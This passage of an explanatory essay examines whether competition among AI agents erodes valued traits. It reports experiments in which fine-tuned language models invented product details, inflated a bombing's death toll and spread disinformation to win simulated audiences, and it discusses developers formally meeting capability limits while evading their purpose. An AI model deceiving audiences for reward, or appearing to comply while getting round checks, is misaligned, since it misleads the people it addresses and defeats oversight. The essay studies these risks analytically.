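| Social media: disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media: encouraging harmful behaviour | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

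Nine of the ten rates rose, and rejection fine-tuning moved all ten in the same directions. One trained model wrote that a watch case was made of silicone, although the product description never mentioned silicone. Another raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80.

These changes came from individual adaptation. One round of training was enough to produce them, without any company failing or losing customers to a rival. Nobody rewarded deception directly. If real sellers train their models on sales figures, the models could become less honest long before selection noticeably changes any seller's market share.

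The evidence that deception won the contests is weaker. The share of sales contests Llama won rose by almost six percentage points, while misrepresentation rose by about three pitches in a thousand. Three measurements of the untrained model's misrepresentation rate ranged from 1.8% to 2.5%, so that rise may be noise. Unless GPT-4o missed a lot of milder exaggeration, most of Llama's gain must have come from better persuasion, and an honest version might have sold almost as well. The abstract makes the gains and harms look more closely linked than they were, because its figures for sales and elections pair gains from one training run with harms from another. The rise in Qwen's social media disinformation is much harder to dismiss.

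Simulated audiences lack many of the ways real customers can punish dishonesty. The simulated customers saw the pitches but not the original product description, so they could not catch an invented detail. They also never received the product, so they could not return it, warn other customers or go to court. El and Zou did test Llama's sales pitches on real people, who preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. This shows that the persuasion works on people, but these people did not receive the products either.

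The results also depend on how the audience is described. When El and Zou described audience members by age, income and similar facts instead of biographies, misrepresentation and populism still increased, but election disinformation did not change on average and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly.

An experiment closer to natural selection suggests the same conclusion. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes populations of 20 agents that sell answers to arithmetic questions. The agents start with slightly different written instructions, and the successful ones pass theirs on with further changes. The agents developed undesirable traits that the market did not directly reward. In a comparison population, success did not affect which agents reproduced. This comparison helps separate the effect of selection from any bias in how the instructions changed.

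### Whether valued traits are a handicap

If competition rewards the traits people value, friction that slows adaptation does not protect those traits and may delay their spread. There is a good case that competition produced many of them. Groups whose members could rely on one another would have beaten other groups, which would explain kindness and loyalty. Anger at cheats keeps such groups together, and curiosity helps animals find better ways to live.

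Fierce competition also doesn't have to make everyone alike. Plankton compete for light and nutrients in water that varies little over great distances, yet many species coexist. When one species becomes common, its enemies specialise in attacking it, and rarer species increase. On this view, slack mostly allows drift. A trait that selection no longer maintains tends to decay, because random changes are more likely to damage it than to turn it into something people value.

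Competition favours cooperation only under certain conditions:

- No agent is powerful enough to ignore all the others.
- Agents can gain more by dealing with each other than by fighting.
- They remember how others have behaved, and expect to meet them again.
- They can communicate well enough to make agreements and warn others about cheats.
- Cheating is possible, but others can usually detect and punish it.
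- They cannot work out exactly when cheating would pay, so they follow general rules such as "never steal".

AI agents could fail to meet several of these conditions. One agent might become far stronger than the rest, or two might merge instead of learning to cooperate. Near-perfect monitoring might prevent cheating so well that agents didn't need trust or loyalty.

The last condition may be the most fragile. Suppose cheating a client gains a company 1 and costs it 20 if the client finds out. If the average client has a 10% chance of finding out, a company that cannot tell clients apart expects to lose 1 on each client it cheats, so it does better to stay honest. A company that can pick out the clients with only a 1% chance of finding out expects to gain 0.8 from cheating each of them. Better forecasting lets the company decide client by client whether to be honest, and the clients least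 able to protect themselves lose most.

That example also shows why friendliness as a means to success is not quite what people value. Most people want others to treat children, the very old and animals well even when they can offer nothing in return. An agent that cooperates only because it helps it succeed has no reason to treat them well in such cases. Cooperation also doesn't explain why the company would keep the sound archive, unless other companies or customers reward it for doing so.

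The argument about drift is weaker when agents use slack deliberately. The archive exists because its owners wanted it and paid for it, not because selection on bookkeeping companies stopped and their budgets drifted. As long as the owners remain in charge and want the same things, slack lets them pursue what they value.

### Races and losing values

In his talk *Can goodness compete?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates two problems that Alexander's essay on Moloch treats as one. In the first, competition leaves everyone worse off than some other arrangement would. For example, two countries in an arms race would both prefer that each had a smaller arsenal. In the second, some agents lose because of what they value, even if nobody wastes anything.

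Carlsmith doubts that agents with good values can always avoid the second problem by copying their rivals' methods. He calls the idea that they can the strategy-stealing assumption, a term from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Under this assumption, someone who wants to fill the universe with happy people could gather resources just as ruthlessly as someone who wants to fill it with paperclips, and the two would differ only in how they used the resources at the end. But some agents refuse to lie or cause suffering, and others have to protect fragile human bodies or want to think carefully before they act.

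Carlsmith's extreme case is a "locust", an agent that wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. It might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner. An agent that wants to use the galaxy for anything else, even paperclips, cannot copy that strategy without giving up what it wants.

Delay affects the two problems differently. In an arms race, it gives both sides time to negotiate, which both have a reason to do. They also have less to undo if they agree before building most of the weapons. But delay doesn't help if they never negotiate and keep arming at the same pace relative to each other.

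Negotiation cannot make locusts stop wanting to grow. If their way of life gives them a growth advantage of 0.01 per period, they need 920 periods to go from 1% of all resources to 99%. Friction that halves the advantage doubles the time to 1,840 periods, but the locusts still reach 99%. The outcome changes only if something else removes the advantage, such as a defence that locusts cannot overcome, or if somebody prevents locusts from arising or gaining power.

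It also matters who bears the delay. A year-long safety test gives careless developers a year's head start if only careful ones run it, but no advantage if every developer has to wait for it. Verification often slows only the agents that choose to do it, because others can avoid the delay by not checking.

Carlsmith believes the best futures would probably require a good deal of restraint on competition, at least against locusts, but warns that restraint could bring tyranny or stagnation. A world of locusts might not be worthless, since they would need intelligence to build spacecraft and fight rivals, and perhaps consciousness comes with intelligence. Carlsmith is more doubtful that cooperation among the strong would extend to the weak, and thinks unrestrained competition could go very badly.

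### What people could do with more time

Assadi describes three ways to stop competition from deciding the future: a world government, strong agreements between many parties, or a defensive advantage so large that communities can safely ignore their rivals. Suppose competition decides the future whenever all three are missing. If, for example, there is a 60% chance that no world government forms, a 60% chance that agreements then fail, and a 60% chance that defence is then too weak, the probability that competition decides the future is at least 0.6³, or about 22%. To dismiss this possibility, someone would need to be very confident that at least one of the three will exist.

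More time would not help all three equally. Countries might form a world government voluntarily over a long period, but Assadi notes that one country could also create one by conquering the others if its economy suddenly grew much faster than theirs. Slower change makes conquest less likely. Most people would probably welcome that, even though it removes one route to restraint. More time improves defence only if defensive technology advances faster than offensive technology, and nobody knows whether it will.

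Agreements would benefit most from delay. Assadi says they fail mainly because the parties do not know each other's strength or cannot commit to keeping their word. Technology might ease both problems, for instance through cryptographic proofs that reveal only a relevant fact. Simple methods sometimes work too. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, divided their waters into numbered spots, drew lots for them and moved along one spot each day. They enforced the system themselves, presumably with little trouble, because a boat in the wrong spot is easy to see.

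AI developers have begun to discuss an agreement of this kind, but cheating on it would be less visible. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits on AI development based partly on perplexity, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A model that always gives the correct next word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10, and a better predictor has a lower perplexity.

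On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how far AI may surpass people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the two as writing that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control over its future.

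If other developers share that preference, they are in a race they would all rather avoid, and an agreement could work. But perplexity measures only how well a model predicts text. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results, can make it much better at solving problems without improving its predictions, so a limit based on perplexity alone might push developers towards more reinforcement learning.

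Compliance is again hard to verify. A developer could formally stay within the limit while its models became more capable in other ways, and a developer that respected the limit's purpose would fall behind. A slower race would give developers time to find a better measure. Until they find one, the agreement could favour developers that only appear to comply, much as unreliable inspection does in Lo and Zhao's model.
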